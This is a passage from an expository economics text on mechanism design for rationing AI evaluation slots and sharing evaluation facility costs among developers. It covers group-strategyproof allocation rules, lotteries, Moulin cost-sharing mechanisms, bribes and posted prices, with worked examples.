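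Many kinds of preferences fall between strict rankings and yes-or-no preferences. If participants may have any ranking with ties, no rule is both efficient and strongly group-strategyproof. *Coalitional strategy-proof house allocation* (Ehlers, 2002) identifies the one largest domain that contains all strict rankings and on which the two properties are compatible. In this domain, each participant ranks slots strictly down to some point and is indifferent between all the slots from there on. For example, a developer may want May most, then March, and not care which of the other months it gets. F's preferences are outside the domain, because F is indifferent between its two favourite slots but needs one of them rather than any other slot.

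A fixed queue shows why indifference at the bottom does less harm. If a developer is indifferent between all the slots left at its turn, the operator can let those later in the queue choose first and give it what remains. If the developer claimed to want a particular slot, it would only take that slot away from them, and in a fixed queue, having fewer slots to choose from never makes anyone better off. F, by contrast, always takes one of two slots that others need, and its lie changes which one.

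On Ehlers's domain, the only rules that are efficient and meet the strong standard are *mixed dictator-pairwise-exchange rules*. Ehlers and Klaus (2004) define them step by step in *Resource-Monotonicity for House Allocation Problems*. At each step, either one participant takes its favourite remaining slot, or two participants divide the remaining slots between them as owners and may trade. In the four-month example above, A, B, C and D could no longer all be owners at once. The operator might let A and C trade first, then B and D.

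Ehlers and Klaus show that when rankings are strict and there are more potential slots than participants, the same rules are the only efficient, strongly group-strategyproof rules under which an extra slot never makes anyone worse off. An operator that expects new testing capacity during the year could well want this property.

Operators often avoid the question by accepting only strict rankings. Pycia and Ünver mention this practice in assigning dormitory rooms and school places and in matching interns to hospitals. But if F has no preference between two clusters, it has to make up an order, and can choose the one that suits a partner.

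### Identical machines

If an operator offers four equal blocks of the same machine in the same month, presumably no developer cares which one it gets. Sandholtz and Tai call ties that everyone shares *objective indifferences*. Participants are indifferent between copies of the same type of item, but rank the types strictly.

Under top trading cycles, each developer must point to a single favourite, so the operator has to break ties in an order fixed in advance. With personal ties, this can block a useful swap. Suppose developer A is indifferent between its own slot and B's, while B prefers A's. If the tie-breaking order puts A's slot first, both point to A and each keeps its own slot, although a swap would have helped B without hurting A. This can't happen if the slots are identical, because B would be indifferent too.

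Sandholtz and Tai prove that, with common ties, top trading cycles is efficient and strongly group-strategyproof again, whatever fixed order breaks the ties. This is partly because developers rank only the types, so none can pretend to prefer one copy to another as a favour to a partner. The result also covers strict rankings, where every type has one copy.

The guarantee doesn't extend much further. Sandholtz and Tai consider domains in which, if a participant may prefer one item to another, it may also have the opposite preference. On any larger domain of this kind, at least one tie-breaking order lets a coalition succeed. The operator therefore has to be sure that the blocks are interchangeable for every developer. Two blocks with the same chips may not be, if one is closer to a developer's data.

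Klaus warns operators that test a rule for bossiness that, with common ties, the usual check is neither necessary nor sufficient. A participant can move from one copy to another, which changes what it receives but not its welfare, and still affect someone else's result. The correct check, together with strategyproofness, is *welfare non-bossiness*, which requires that a participant that doesn't change its own welfare doesn't change anyone else's. Dominant resource fairness needed the same correction for the developer with storage it couldn't use.

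Ma's uniqueness result does not hold under common ties. Klaus constructs another rule for five participants, three owning one type of item and two owning another. The rule is efficient and strongly group-strategyproof, and it leaves nobody worse off than with their own item, but it differs from top trading cycles under every tie-breaking order. A computer search found no such rule for two types and fewer than five participants. Operators with identical machines therefore have slightly more rules to choose from, although no one has described the full set.

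### Several slots each

A developer may want a cluster in both spring and autumn, or two months of testing for the same model. The natural extension of top trading cycles, which gives each developer priority for some slots and lets it assemble a bundle, rarely works.

Pápai studied the problem in 2001 for participants that can have any strict ranking of bundles, so slots may be worth more together than apart, or less. The compatible rules are *sequential dictatorships*, in which one developer takes whichever bundle it likes, a second takes whichever it likes from the rest, and so on. Who chooses next may depend on what earlier developers took, unlike in a fixed queue.

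The theorem appears in two forms. *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* (2015) reports that sequential dictatorships are the only rules that are strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) replaces efficiency with *citizen sovereignty*, which requires only that every allocation be possible under some reports. The second form is stronger because every efficient rule satisfies citizen sovereignty. If every participant ranks its own bundle in an allocation first, an efficient rule must choose that allocation.

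Bundles lead to dictatorship for the reason that Root and Ahn gave for common tests: the same developer must prevail in any two conflicts that share A's favourite or B's. With one slot each, conflicts over different slots don't overlap in this way, but bundles connect them:

| A's favourite | B's favourite | What it shares with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | Slot 1 | |
| Slot 1 | Slots 1 and 2 | A's favourite |
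| Slot 2 | Slots 1 and 2 | B's favourite |
| Slot 2 | Slot 2 | A's favourite |

If A wins in the first row, it must win in all four. The developer with priority for slot 1 therefore also has priority for slot 2 and, by the same reasoning, for every other slot.

The drawback is that the first developer in line may take everything. An operator can limit this by capping the number of slots per developer. Root and Ahn note that sequential dictatorships remain efficient and strongly group-strategyproof under any constraint on the possible allocations, provided efficiency is judged only among the allocations the constraint permits. But limits on numbers don't necessarily make other rules possible. Pycia and Ünver credit Hatfield (2009) with extending the dictatorship results to group-strategyproof rules that give each participant a fixed quota.

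Requiring that additional slots never hurt anyone narrows the choice of rules further. When each developer gets one slot, this requirement still allows rules under which pairs of developers trade, but when each can get several, Ehlers and Klaus report that it allows only serial dictatorships, in which developers choose in an order that doesn't depend on what anyone takes.

An operator that can accept the weak standard can use Shah and Verma's rule if developers simply find each bundle adequate or inadequate. The rule works for bundles of any size and puts the number of satisfied developers before any order of priority, so a developer that could manage with one month doesn't receive three if those months could satisfy someone else.

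### Equal chances

A fixed queue always favours the same developers, so an operator may want to draw the order by lot. In a *random serial dictatorship*, every order is equally likely, so developers who rank the options the same way have the same chances. The allocation is always efficient. Two developers can gain by lying together, although no developer can gain by lying alone.

Suppose A and B rank three slots 1, 2, 3, while C ranks them 2, 3, 1. *Essays on Matching Theory* (Zhang, 2017) uses these rankings to show what happens if A and B both pretend to rank the slots 2, 1, 3.

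| Order drawn | Slots of A, B, C if all are truthful | Slots of A, B, C if A and B lie |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| A, C, B | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| B, A, C | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B, C, A | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| C, B, A | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |

A and B each keep a 1/2 chance of slot 1. Their chance of slot 2 rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and their chance of slot 3, which they like least, falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Both are better off no matter how much they care about the differences between slots, so the rule fails even the weak standard. C is worse off because its chance of slot 2 falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

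The gain comes from the orders in which C's turn falls between A's and B's. If the order is A, C, B, A takes slot 2 before C can, and B gets slot 1 instead of slot 3. A is worse off in this case, but it is just as likely to benefit. If A lied alone, its chance of slot 1 would drop to 1/6 and B's would rise to 5/6, so B is strongly tempted to break the agreement.

The operator can remove most of the problem by drawing and publishing the order before anyone submits a ranking. Once A knows that it chooses first, it would lose slot 1 by lying. Each possible order is a serial dictatorship that meets the strong standard, and developers still have equal chances before the draw. A and B could sign a binding agreement before the draw, but without one the helper would do better to back out.

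If developers have to report before the draw, a better-designed lottery would not fully solve the problem. In *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems*, Bade (2016) shows that, with at least three participants and three items, no rule is group-strategyproof if its final allocation is always efficient and it gives participants with identical reports identical chances. Bade counts a joint lie as successful unless it gives some member an unambiguously worse lottery.

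The proof uses three developers, A, B and C, that all rank the slots 1, 2, 3, so each has a one-third chance of each slot. If only A changes its report to 2, 1, 3, an efficient rule never gives it slot 1, because A and whoever held slot 2 would both prefer to swap. B and C then each have a one-half chance of slot 1. If only B changes its report to 1, 3, 2, an efficient rule never gives it slot 2, because B and whoever held slot 3 would both prefer to swap. A and C then each have a one-half chance of slot 2.

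Now let both lie. B's change only reorders slots 2 and 3, so strategyproofness keeps its chance of slot 1 at the one-half that A's lie gave it, up from one-third. A's change only reorders slots 1 and 2, so its total chance of getting one of those two stays at the level that B's lie gave it:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6},$$

up from 2/3. B gains if it mainly wants slot 1, and A gains if it mainly wants to avoid slot 3. Developers with other priorities might not find this lie worthwhile. B, for example, gets slot 3 whenever it misses slot 1, under random serial dictatorship.

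Bade also shows that random serial dictatorship is non-bossy. The theorem that coalitions can't beat a strategyproof and non-bossy rule holds for deterministic rules but not for lotteries, so an operator can't conclude from these two properties alone that a lottery withstands coalitions.

Zhang's result shows a more serious failure in the lotteries it covers, because every member of the coalition gains whatever its priorities. It requires a few additional fairness conditions, all mild, such as giving developers with the same favourite slot the same chance of getting it. Random serial dictatorship meets these conditions, and so does *probabilistic serial*, another well-known lottery, in which participants acquire probability shares of their favourite remaining items at equal speed. Zhang calls such rules "strongly group manipulable", meaning they fail the weak standard.

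An operator could instead assign the starting slots at random and then run top trading cycles, but each developer would have exactly the same chances of getting each slot as in a random queue. *Balanced House Allocation* credits Bade with extending this equivalence in 2020 to suitably symmetric versions of all efficient, group-strategyproof rules.

Exceptions arise when developers have little to disagree about. The theorems in Zhang (2020), *When are efficient and fair assignment mechanisms group strategy-proof?*, imply that random serial dictatorship is group-strategyproof when there are only two slots, at least three developers, and every developer would take either slot over nothing. With more slots, Zhang finds that the impossibilities persist unless the possible preferences have a tier structure, which roughly means that everyone ranks certain groups of slots in the same order. The ballot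 planned for the UK's cloud call is simpler still. If the awards are equal and every company in the ballot wants one, the companies have nothing to rank, and no joint report can change anyone's chances.

For yes-or-no preferences, it matters in the same way whether the draw comes before or after the reports. Shah and Verma show that if the operator picks at random among all the allocations their rule considers best, no participant prefers another's chances to its own, provided at least one participant would not be satisfied with receiving nothing. The operator can get the same lottery by drawing the tie-breaking order at random. If it publishes that order before the developers report, they report to a fixed rule that meets the weak standard.

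### Slots with fixed priorities

An evaluator may want to rank the developers itself, perhaps by release date for one slot and by security risk for another. *Deferred acceptance* is the usual rule for respecting such priorities. Each developer applies for its favourite slot, and the evaluator provisionally gives each slot to the applicant with the highest priority for it. Rejected developers apply for their next choice, which may displace the developer holding that slot, and the process continues until there are no new rejections.

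Suppose the priority order among developers A, B and C is A, B, C for slot 1 and C, A, B for slot 2. A prefers slot 2 to slot 1, C prefers slot 1 to slot 2, and B can use only slot 1. A applies for slot 2, while B and C apply for slot 1, and C loses to B. C then displaces A from slot 2, and A displaces B from slot 1. A ends up with slot 1 and C with slot 2, although both would rather swap. B gets nothing, but if it hadn't applied, A and C would each have got their preferred slot.

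B loses nothing by doing the favour, so the rule fails the strong standard. *Strategy-Proofness in Markets with Indivisibilities* (Ehlers, 2012) summarises Ergin's 2002 result that this happens exactly when priorities contain a cycle. Here, A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C for slot 1, but C is ahead of A for slot 2. Without such a cycle, deferred acceptance is both efficient and strongly group-strategyproof. If an operator uses the same priority order for every slot, there are no cycles, and the rule becomes a serial dictatorship.

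Even with cycles, no coalition of developers can make all its members strictly better off by misreporting preferences, as Mandal (2024) notes in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*. This guarantee covers only the developers. If evaluators could choose what priorities to report, they might gain by misreporting them, even acting alone.

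## Sharing the cost of an evaluation facility

Some evaluation resources can serve every developer that wants them once someone has paid to set them up, so they don't have to be rationed. A secure test site or a new suite of hazard tests may cost about as much to set up for one developer as for three. Each developer reports the most it would pay, and the operator has to decide who joins and at what price.

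Suppose a facility costs 90 however many developers use it, and access is worth 50 to developer A, 40 to B and 25 to C (invented figures, like the others in this section). The total value is 115, so the facility would leave the developers 25 better off in total. The operator knows the cost but not how much each developer values access.

### Offering shares until nobody refuses

The usual rule for this problem is the *Moulin mechanism*, named after the economist Hervé Moulin. The operator offers each developer a share of the cost, drops those that reported less than their share, recalculates the shares for the rest, and repeats until everyone left accepts. Developers report only once, and the operator works through the rounds itself. With equal shares, the example goes badly:

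| Round | Developers left | Share each | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 30 | C, whose value is 25 |
| 2 | A, B | 45 | B, whose value is 40 |
| 3 | A | 90 | A, whose value is 50 |

The operator builds nothing, and the developers miss out on the gain of 25. C could rescue the facility by reporting 30. All three would then pay 30, which would leave A 20 better off, B 10 better off and C 5 worse off. The strong standard doesn't count this as a successful lie, because C loses. (A could afford to compensate C, but only through a side payment outside the rule.)

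The rule withstands coalitions because no developer's share rises when others join. Economists call such shares *cross-monotonic*. If $\xi_i(S)$ is developer $i$'s share when the operator serves the set $S$, the condition is

$$\xi_i(T) \le \xi_i(S) \quad \text{whenever } i \in S \subseteq T.$$

Equal shares of a fixed cost meet this condition, since each share falls from 90 to 45 to 30 as the group grows from one member to three. The rule is also *budget-balanced*, meaning the payments add up to exactly the cost.

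*Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, working paper 1996, journal article 2001) proves that cross-monotonic shares meet the strong standard. A slightly simpler version of the proof follows. Call a set of developers *willing* if every member values access at no less than its share when the operator serves exactly that set. Under truthful reports, the procedure never drops a member of a willing set, because while all the members remain, each one's share is no higher than it would be in that set alone, and none refuses. The final set $S$ therefore contains every willing set, and it is willing itself.

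Now suppose that a coalition lies, the operator serves $S'$ instead of $S$, and no member loses. Everyone in the combined set $S \cup S'$ can then afford its share. Those in $S$ could afford theirs before, and adding developers never raises a share. Among those in $S'$ but not in $S$, the developers outside the coalition accepted truthfully. The coalition members would have got nothing by telling the truth, so they can't now be paying more than their value, or they would have lost by lying. The combined set is therefore willing, so it lies inside $S$ and the lie brought in nobody new. Coalition members that still have access share the cost with the same developers or fewer, so they pay at least as much as before. The other members get nothing, so nobody in the coalition gains.

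Moulin also proved a converse for *submodular* costs, where the cost of adding a developer never rises as the operator serves more of the others. A fixed cost is the extreme case, because the first developer adds 90 and the rest add nothing. Every budget-balanced and strongly group-strategyproof rule then gives developers the same net results as a Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares, provided the rule meets three mild conditions: it never charges a developer more than it reported, never pays anyone to join, and lets any developer secure a place by reporting a high enough value.

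### Shares for unequal needs

Developers may need different parts of a facility. Suppose a secure site costs 60, and B and C also need a biology laboratory that costs 30. A developer's *Shapley share* is the amount by which its arrival raises the cost, averaged over all the orders in which the developers could arrive:

$$\xi_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|!} \sum_{\sigma} \Big[ C\big(P_i^{\sigma} \cup \{i\}\big) - C\big(P_i^{\sigma}\big) \Big].$$

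Here $C$ gives the cost of serving a set of developers, $\sigma$ runs over the possible orders of arrival, and $P_i^{\sigma}$ contains the developers that arrive before $i$. Each user of an item is equally likely to be the first to need it, so the formula splits the item's cost equally among its users. A pays 20 for the site, while B and C each pay 20 for the site and 15 for the laboratory. If C drops out, A's share rises to 30 and B's to 60. Shapley shares are cross-monotonic when costs are submodular.

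An operator can also put the developers in a fixed order and charge each one for whatever those ahead of it have not paid for. A then pays 60, B pays 30 and C pays nothing. These shares are also cross-monotonic, and Moulin and Shenker suggest them for cases where some participants have stronger claims than others, for example because they helped develop the facility.

### Truthfulness, budget balance and efficiency

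An efficient rule would build the 90-unit facility whenever the total value exceeded 90. If the rule were also strategyproof, its prices would be too low to cover the cost. B and C's values add up to 65, so an efficient rule serves A whenever A reports more than 25. A's price must be the same for all those reports, or A would give whichever report got the lowest price. The price can't be more than 25, because A would then pay more than it reported when its report was just above 25. It can't be less either. If it were 20 and A's true value were 22, A would gain by reporting 26. A therefore pays 25. By the same reasoning, B pays 15 and C pays nothing, so the operator collects 40 and is 50 short.

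Green, Kohlberg and Laffont, and separately Roberts, proved in the 1970s that the conflict is general. *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) recounts that even very simple problems have no rule that is truthful, budget-balanced and efficient. An operator can choose a rule with any two of these properties.

Moulin and Shenker call the efficient rule in the example the *marginal contribution mechanism*. It is closely related to the pivotal mechanism, but it can run a deficit, whereas the pivotal mechanism can run a surplus. They prove that every efficient, strategyproof rule gives each developer the same net benefit if it never charges developers more than the value they reported and never pays them to join. An operator that wants all these properties therefore has no choice about prices.

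The rule also has no protection against coalitions. If A reports 65 instead of 50, the reports of A and C add up to 90, so B's price falls from 15 to zero. A still pays 25, so it can help B at no cost to itself and without telling B. If B also reports 65, A's price falls to zero too. All three developers use the facility for free, and the operator has to cover the whole 90. A and B both gain, so the rule fails even the weak standard.

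Moulin and Shenker conclude that it is better to give up efficiency than budget balance. That seems right for rival developers, who could otherwise increase a public funder's bill by exaggerating.

### The smallest worst-case loss

The loss from giving up efficiency has a limit. Suppose the operator offers equal shares and builds nothing. The highest value must then be below 90, the second highest below 45 and the third below 30, since otherwise the top one, two or three developers would have accepted. The total value is therefore less than 165, and the loss is less than

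$$90\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) - 90 = 75.$$

The original example loses only 25, but values just under 90, 45 and 30 would bring the loss close to 75. Equal shares can also waste value when the operator does build. If B's value were 45, A and B would accept 45 each, and C would stay out even though serving it would cost nothing. The same limits on the values of excluded developers keep this kind of loss below 75 too. For $n$ developers and a fixed cost $c$, the worst-case loss is

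$$c\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right).$$

No other cross-monotonic shares that cover the cost can lower this limit. When all three developers join, at least one pays 30 or more. When only the other two remain, at least one of them pays 45 or more, and the last would have to pay 90 alone. If each developer's value is just below the share found for it in this way, all three drop out and the loss again approaches 75 or more. Moulin and Shenker prove more generally that, for any submodular cost, Shapley shares have a smaller worst-case loss than any other cross-monotonic shares that cover the cost exactly. Their theorem doesn't assume that the operator cares about fairness. Under the fixed order, the first developer to join would have to pay the full 90, so three developers with values just under 90 would all refuse, for a much larger loss of almost 180.

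The sum grows slowly with the number of developers, reaching 97.5 for four and about 174 for ten. But the marginal contribution mechanism's deficit never exceeds the cost of 90 if everyone is truthful.

The theorem compares equal shares only with other cross-monotonic shares. Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015), in *On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good*, consider every strategyproof rule that never runs a deficit and never leaves a developer worse off for taking part. Among these rules, equal sharing has the smallest worst-case loss only when there are two developers. With more than two, an operator that doesn't insist on the strong standard and exact budget balance may achieve a smaller worst-case loss.

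Roughgarden and Sundararajan measure losses relative to the cost because no truthful rule that covers the cost can guarantee a fixed fraction of the possible gain. In the 90-unit example, the developers got none of that gain. The operator can guarantee a fraction if access is worth much more than it costs. If the possible gain is at least twice the cost, Shapley shares guarantee three developers at least 58 per cent of the gain.

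A subsidy can also help. If a public funder paid 15 of the 90, the operator could offer shares of 25, and A, B and C would all accept. The funder's 15 would produce a net gain of 25. But a subsidy can lead to a facility that isn't worth its cost. Three developers that each valued access at 25 would accept the same offer, although the facility would cost 90 and be worth only 75 to them in total.

### Capacity limits

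Many testing costs are not submodular. Suppose a testing team costs 30 and can test two models, so a third model requires a second team. Equal shares then rise from 15 to 20 when a third developer joins. If access is worth 18 to A, 18 to B and 25 to C, A and B refuse to pay 20. C then refuses to pay 30 alone, and nobody gets a test. But if A claims access is worth 20, only B drops out, and A and C pay 15 each. A gains 3 by lying, without help from the others, so the rule isn't even strategyproof.

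Choosing different cross-monotonic shares can't solve the problem. *Cost Sharing Schemes* (Immorlica and Sabharwal, 2005) gives the proof for a cost of this form. Two developers on their own pay 30 between them. Under cross-monotonic shares, no developer pays more when another joins, so any two still pay at most 30 between them when all three take part. The payments of the three possible pairs add up to at most 90, and this counts each developer twice, so the three developers pay at most 45 in total, but the two teams cost 60.

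In larger problems, the shortfall can be worse. Suppose a testing session costs 1 and can take one text model, one image model, or one of each. There are ten developers of each type. Testing all ten text models and one image model takes ten sessions, which cost 10 in total. Under cross-monotonic shares, each text developer pays at most what it would pay if only it and that image developer took part. Averaged over all such pairs, either the text side or the image side pays at most half the cost of the session. If it is the text side, then for at least one image developer, the ten text developers pay at most 5 in total. That image developer pays at most 1, so the operator recovers at most 6 of the 10. The same argument works if the image side pays less. As the number of developers of each type grows, the fraction that the operator can be sure of recovering falls towards a half.

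The limit is lower still if the operator also chooses which sites to open and the total includes the cost of connecting each developer to a site. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) prove that no cross-monotonic shares can guarantee to recover more than a third of the cost in this *facility location* problem, and a known method achieves a third.

### Recovering more under the weak standard

An operator with limited capacity can recover more of its costs by making its offers in sequence. In the example with testing teams, it could first offer A and B a share of the first team for 15 each. If both accept, it offers C the second team for 30. If A or B refuses, the round ends before C receives an offer, and C can share the first team with the remaining developer for 15 each. If all three accept, they pay 15, 15 and 30, which covers the full cost of 60.

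This rule is an *acyclic mechanism*, a type introduced in *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms* (Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2008). C's share would fall from 30 to 15 if A left, so the shares aren't cross-monotonic. But the operator never makes a developer a lower offer than before. The first coalition member to depart from its truthful answer therefore can't end up strictly better off, so the rule meets the weak standard. Milgrom and Segal used the same argument for clock auctions.

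The strong standard fails. If access is worth exactly 15 to A, A gains nothing by joining, so it can refuse and save C 15 without losing anything. C also has reason to complain that it pays twice as much as A and B for the same test.

For facility location, Mehta and colleagues give an acyclic mechanism that recovers at least 62 per cent of the cost, compared with a third for Moulin mechanisms. The difference is larger for *vertex cover*, another problem they study. Applied to developers, this is the case where each developer has two sites it can use, and the operator must open at least one of them for each developer it serves. Their acyclic mechanism recovers at least half the cost, while the fraction that Moulin mechanisms can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of developers grows.

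Brenner and Schäfer later showed how to build an acyclic mechanism from any method of finding a reasonably cheap plan. If the method's plans never cost more than, say, twice the minimum, the mechanism recovers at least half the cost. With only a few developers, the operator can probably find the cheapest plan by checking every possibility, and then recover the full cost.

### Developers that are indifferent about joining

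When a developer's value equals its share, joining and staying out are equally good for it, but the strong standard requires the rule to include it. Suppose C values the 90-unit facility at exactly 30. If the rule drops indifferent developers, C's truthful report again leads to nothing being built. C could instead report 31 and pay 30, which would make A and B better off and leave C no worse off, so the rule fails the standard.

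The opposite holds if an extra developer raises the others' costs. If an indifferent developer is included, it can then lower the others' costs by staying out, without losing anything itself.

Juarez (2012), in *Group Strategyproof Cost Sharing*, shows that a strongly group-strategyproof rule must be a cross-monotonic mechanism if it always serves indifferent developers, and a *sequential* mechanism, which approaches developers one after another, if it never serves them. Both results hold for any cost function. Juarez recommends cross-monotonic mechanisms when the operator wants to treat participants symmetrically and sequential mechanisms when the good is scarce.

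*A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* (Pountourakis and Vidali, 2010) gives an example with four participants in which no choice works. A and B value access highly enough to be certain of a place, while C and D value it at exactly 30.

| Developers served | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 30 | 30 | – | – |
| A, B, C | 20 | 30 | 30 | – |
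| A, B, D | 30 | 20 | – | 30 |
| A, B, C, D | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Whichever set the rule chooses, A or B pays 30. If A pays 30, C can report a high value and D can report that it doesn't want access, which reduces A's price to 20. If B pays 30, C and D can swap these reports to reduce B's price in the same way. In either case, C and D have a net gain of zero, the same as if they had told the truth.

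Pountourakis and Vidali find the exact conditions that payments must meet to avoid such problems. One condition applies whenever there are some developers the operator must serve and others it could add. Among the sets it could then serve, at least one must charge every member the lowest price that member would pay in any of those sets. The table violates this condition because A and B never pay 20 together. The conditions allow some rules that aren't Moulin mechanisms, but for some families of costs, no strongly group-strategyproof rule can guarantee recovering any fixed fraction of the cost.

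### Which evaluation costs fit

Moulin mechanisms suit one-time costs for things that developers can all use without interfering with each other, such as a secure site, a test suite or procedures for handling confidential models. The operator must know these costs before it makes offers, and must be able to exclude developers that don't pay. For example, it couldn't charge for a test suite it had already published.

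Staff costs add up across models if each test takes a known number of hours and the evaluator can hire as many people as it needs. *On Groves mechanisms for costly inclusion* (2023) points out that the conflict between the three goals then disappears, because the operator can offer each developer a test at what that test costs. When a facility has both shared costs and staff costs, each developer's Shapley share is the cost of its own test plus an equal part of the shared cost. The total cost is still submodular, so the strong guarantee holds.

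The guarantee is at risk when specialist staff or secure rooms are scarce, as they appear to be at the US government's testing centre. An extra developer may then require a second team or make everyone wait. Moulin and Shenker report that if each additional developer costs more than the last, essentially the only rules that satisfy both budget balance and the strong standard are those that charge developers their additional costs in a fixed order. The operator would then have to treat some developers worse than others with identical needs. To avoid this, it can offer only as many places as its existing staff can handle, but it then has to ration those places instead of sharing a cost.

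## Side payments, resale and rivalry between developers

The guarantees so far assume that coalition members can't compensate each other and that each developer cares only about its own allocation. Developers that buy cloud capacity from each other, share investors and compete for the same customers may well violate both assumptions. Many of the rules described above then no longer protect against coalitions, and some don't protect against even a single developer.

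### Paying another developer to lie

In the 90-unit facility example, C could rescue the project by reporting 30 instead of its true value of 25, but it would lose 5. Suppose A pays C 10 to do so. A's gain falls from 20 to 10, and C's loss of 5 becomes a gain of 5. Any payment between 5 and 20 leaves both better off, even though the rule meets the strong standard. The lie does no harm here, because B also gains 10 and the three shares cover the cost.

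Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, give a more extreme example of the same rule. A hundred participants can share a good that costs 100. One values it at 0.99, 98 value it at 1, and the last values it at 100. If all are truthful, the first participant refuses to pay 1, the share rises above 1, and everyone drops out except the last, who pays the full 100 and gains nothing. If the first reports 1 instead, everyone pays 1. The first participant then loses 0.01, and the last gains 99.

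Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule *bribe-proof* if it is strategyproof and no participant can pay another to misreport so that both end up better off. Suppose $j$ pays $i$ an amount $b$ to report $r_i'$ instead of its true $d_i$. If $u$ includes payments to the operator, the bribe works when

$$u_i\big(f(r_i', d_{-i})\big) + b > u_i\big(f(d)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad u_j\big(f(r_i', d_{-i})\big) - b > u_j\big(f(d)\big).$$

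Some amount $b$ satisfies both conditions exactly when the lie raises the combined payoff of $i$ and $j$. Bribe-proofness excludes almost all rules, even though it covers only pairs and only one member of the pair lies.

### Why fixed prices keep appearing

Under a bribe-proof rule, one participant's report usually can't affect another's payoff. Schummer proves this for cases where there are finitely many outcomes and any preferences in the domain can change gradually into any others without leaving it. The result holds because a participant close to indifferent loses very little by lying. For example, a developer that values access at 30.01 loses only 0.01 by refusing a price of 30. If its refusal were worth 5 to another developer, the two could easily agree on a bribe.

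Goldberg and Hartline make this argument exact for participants that either get access or don't. Let $x_B(r)$ be B's chance of access if it reports $r$. Under a strategyproof rule, a developer with true value $v$ loses at most $(r-v)\big(x_B(r)-x_B(v)\big)$ by reporting $r$. A can't gain more than this from the lie, or it would bribe B. Now divide the distance from $v$ to $r$ into $k$ equal steps, and apply the limit at each step to a developer whose true value is where the step begins. Each step is only $1/k$ as long, while the changes in B's chance add up to the same total as before. A's gain over all the steps is therefore at most

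$$\frac{1}{k}\,(r-v)\big(x_B(r)-x_B(v)\big).$$

The number of steps can be as large as we like, so A can't gain anything. The same argument in the other direction shows that A can't lose anything either. This is true for every value A could have, so A's price can't depend on B's report.

That leaves only *posted prices*, where the operator sets a take-it-or-leave-it price for each developer before anyone reports. Posted prices withstand coalitions of any size, even with side payments, because no member's answer affects the others. The coalition's total is therefore highest when each member does what is best for itself.

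This protection limits the operator's flexibility in setting prices. If the operator posts a price of 30 for the 90-unit facility, A and B accept, C refuses, and it is 30 short. At 25, all three accept and it is 15 short. It can't adjust the price to the number of developers that join, because each developer's answer would then affect the price the others pay.

A single block of compute is harder still, because two developers might both accept. The operator can make an offer to just one developer, chosen at random. With values of 100, 90 and 40 and a price of zero, the block is worth 76.7 on average to whoever gets it, compared with 100 under an efficient rule. The loss can be much larger. Goldberg and Hartline show that posted prices can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible value. Suppose a rule guaranteed half. When only one of three developers wants the block, that developer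 would have to get it at least half the time. Its chance can't depend on the others' reports, so when all three want the block, each would still have to get it at least half the time. The rule would then hand out at least 1.5 blocks on average, when only one exists.

If the good isn't scarce, a price of zero is efficient but raises no money. When values can lie anywhere between 1 and 100, posted prices can't guarantee more than about 22 per cent of the revenue from the best single price chosen with hindsight. Goldberg and Hartline also design auctions that randomly round the number of bidders at each price, so that a small coalition is unlikely to be able to manipulate them. These auctions need many more winners than colluders, so they are unlikely to help with only a handful of frontier developers.

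Fixed prices appear in auctions for one object even without side payments. *Characterizing pairwise strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with money* (Shinozaki, 2022) shows that if a rule must not affect participants with no interest in the object, the only strongly group-strategyproof rules are *priority rules*. The operator fixes an order and a personal price for each participant in advance, and the object goes to the first participant in the order willing to pay its price. The result is the same if the operator guards only against pairs, or only against pairs whose agreement neither member would want to break, so assuming that colluders will betray each other doesn't make other rules possible.

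Developers can use bribes to get around a priority rule. Suppose B is offered a block first and A second, both at a price of 50, and the block is worth 90 to B and 100 to A. B would gain 40 by buying it. If B refuses, A can buy it and gain 50. A can therefore pay B 45 to refuse, which leaves B with 45 instead of 40 and A with 5 instead of nothing. The bribe works even though prices are fixed, because A gets an offer only if B refuses.

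When everyone must share one decision, posted prices usually aren't available either, because a common test affects both A and B, whereas B's purchase of access needn't affect A. Schummer shows that if preferences are varied enough, a bribe-proof rule must choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports. One exception is the median rule when everyone loses the same amount for each unit of distance from their ideal. Suppose three developers want joint testing periods of 2, 4 and 7 weeks, and each loses 1 for every week by which the period misses its ideal. The median is 4. An extra week would gain the third developer 1 but lose the second 1, so no bribe could leave both better off. If the third developer lost 2 per week instead, it could pay the second 1.50 to report 5. The exception also disappears if the period must be a whole number of weeks. If the second developer's ideal were 4.4 weeks,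 changing the period from 4 weeks to 5 would lose it only 0.2, and the third developer would gain enough to pay for that.

*Multidimensional bargaining and posted prices* also derives posted prices for a buyer and a seller who bargain over several goods, and *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) derives them for blockchain fees when there is a single bidder.

Even posted prices fail if the party that collects the money joins the coalition, as *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) illustrates. Suppose an evaluator charges 30 for a test suite that costs nothing to share, and developer C values it at 20. C can pay the 30 in return for a secret refund of 20. C then gains 10, and the evaluator keeps 10 it wouldn't otherwise have received. A cloud provider that sold compute at posted prices to developers it had invested in could make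 a similar arrangement.

### What colluders have to know

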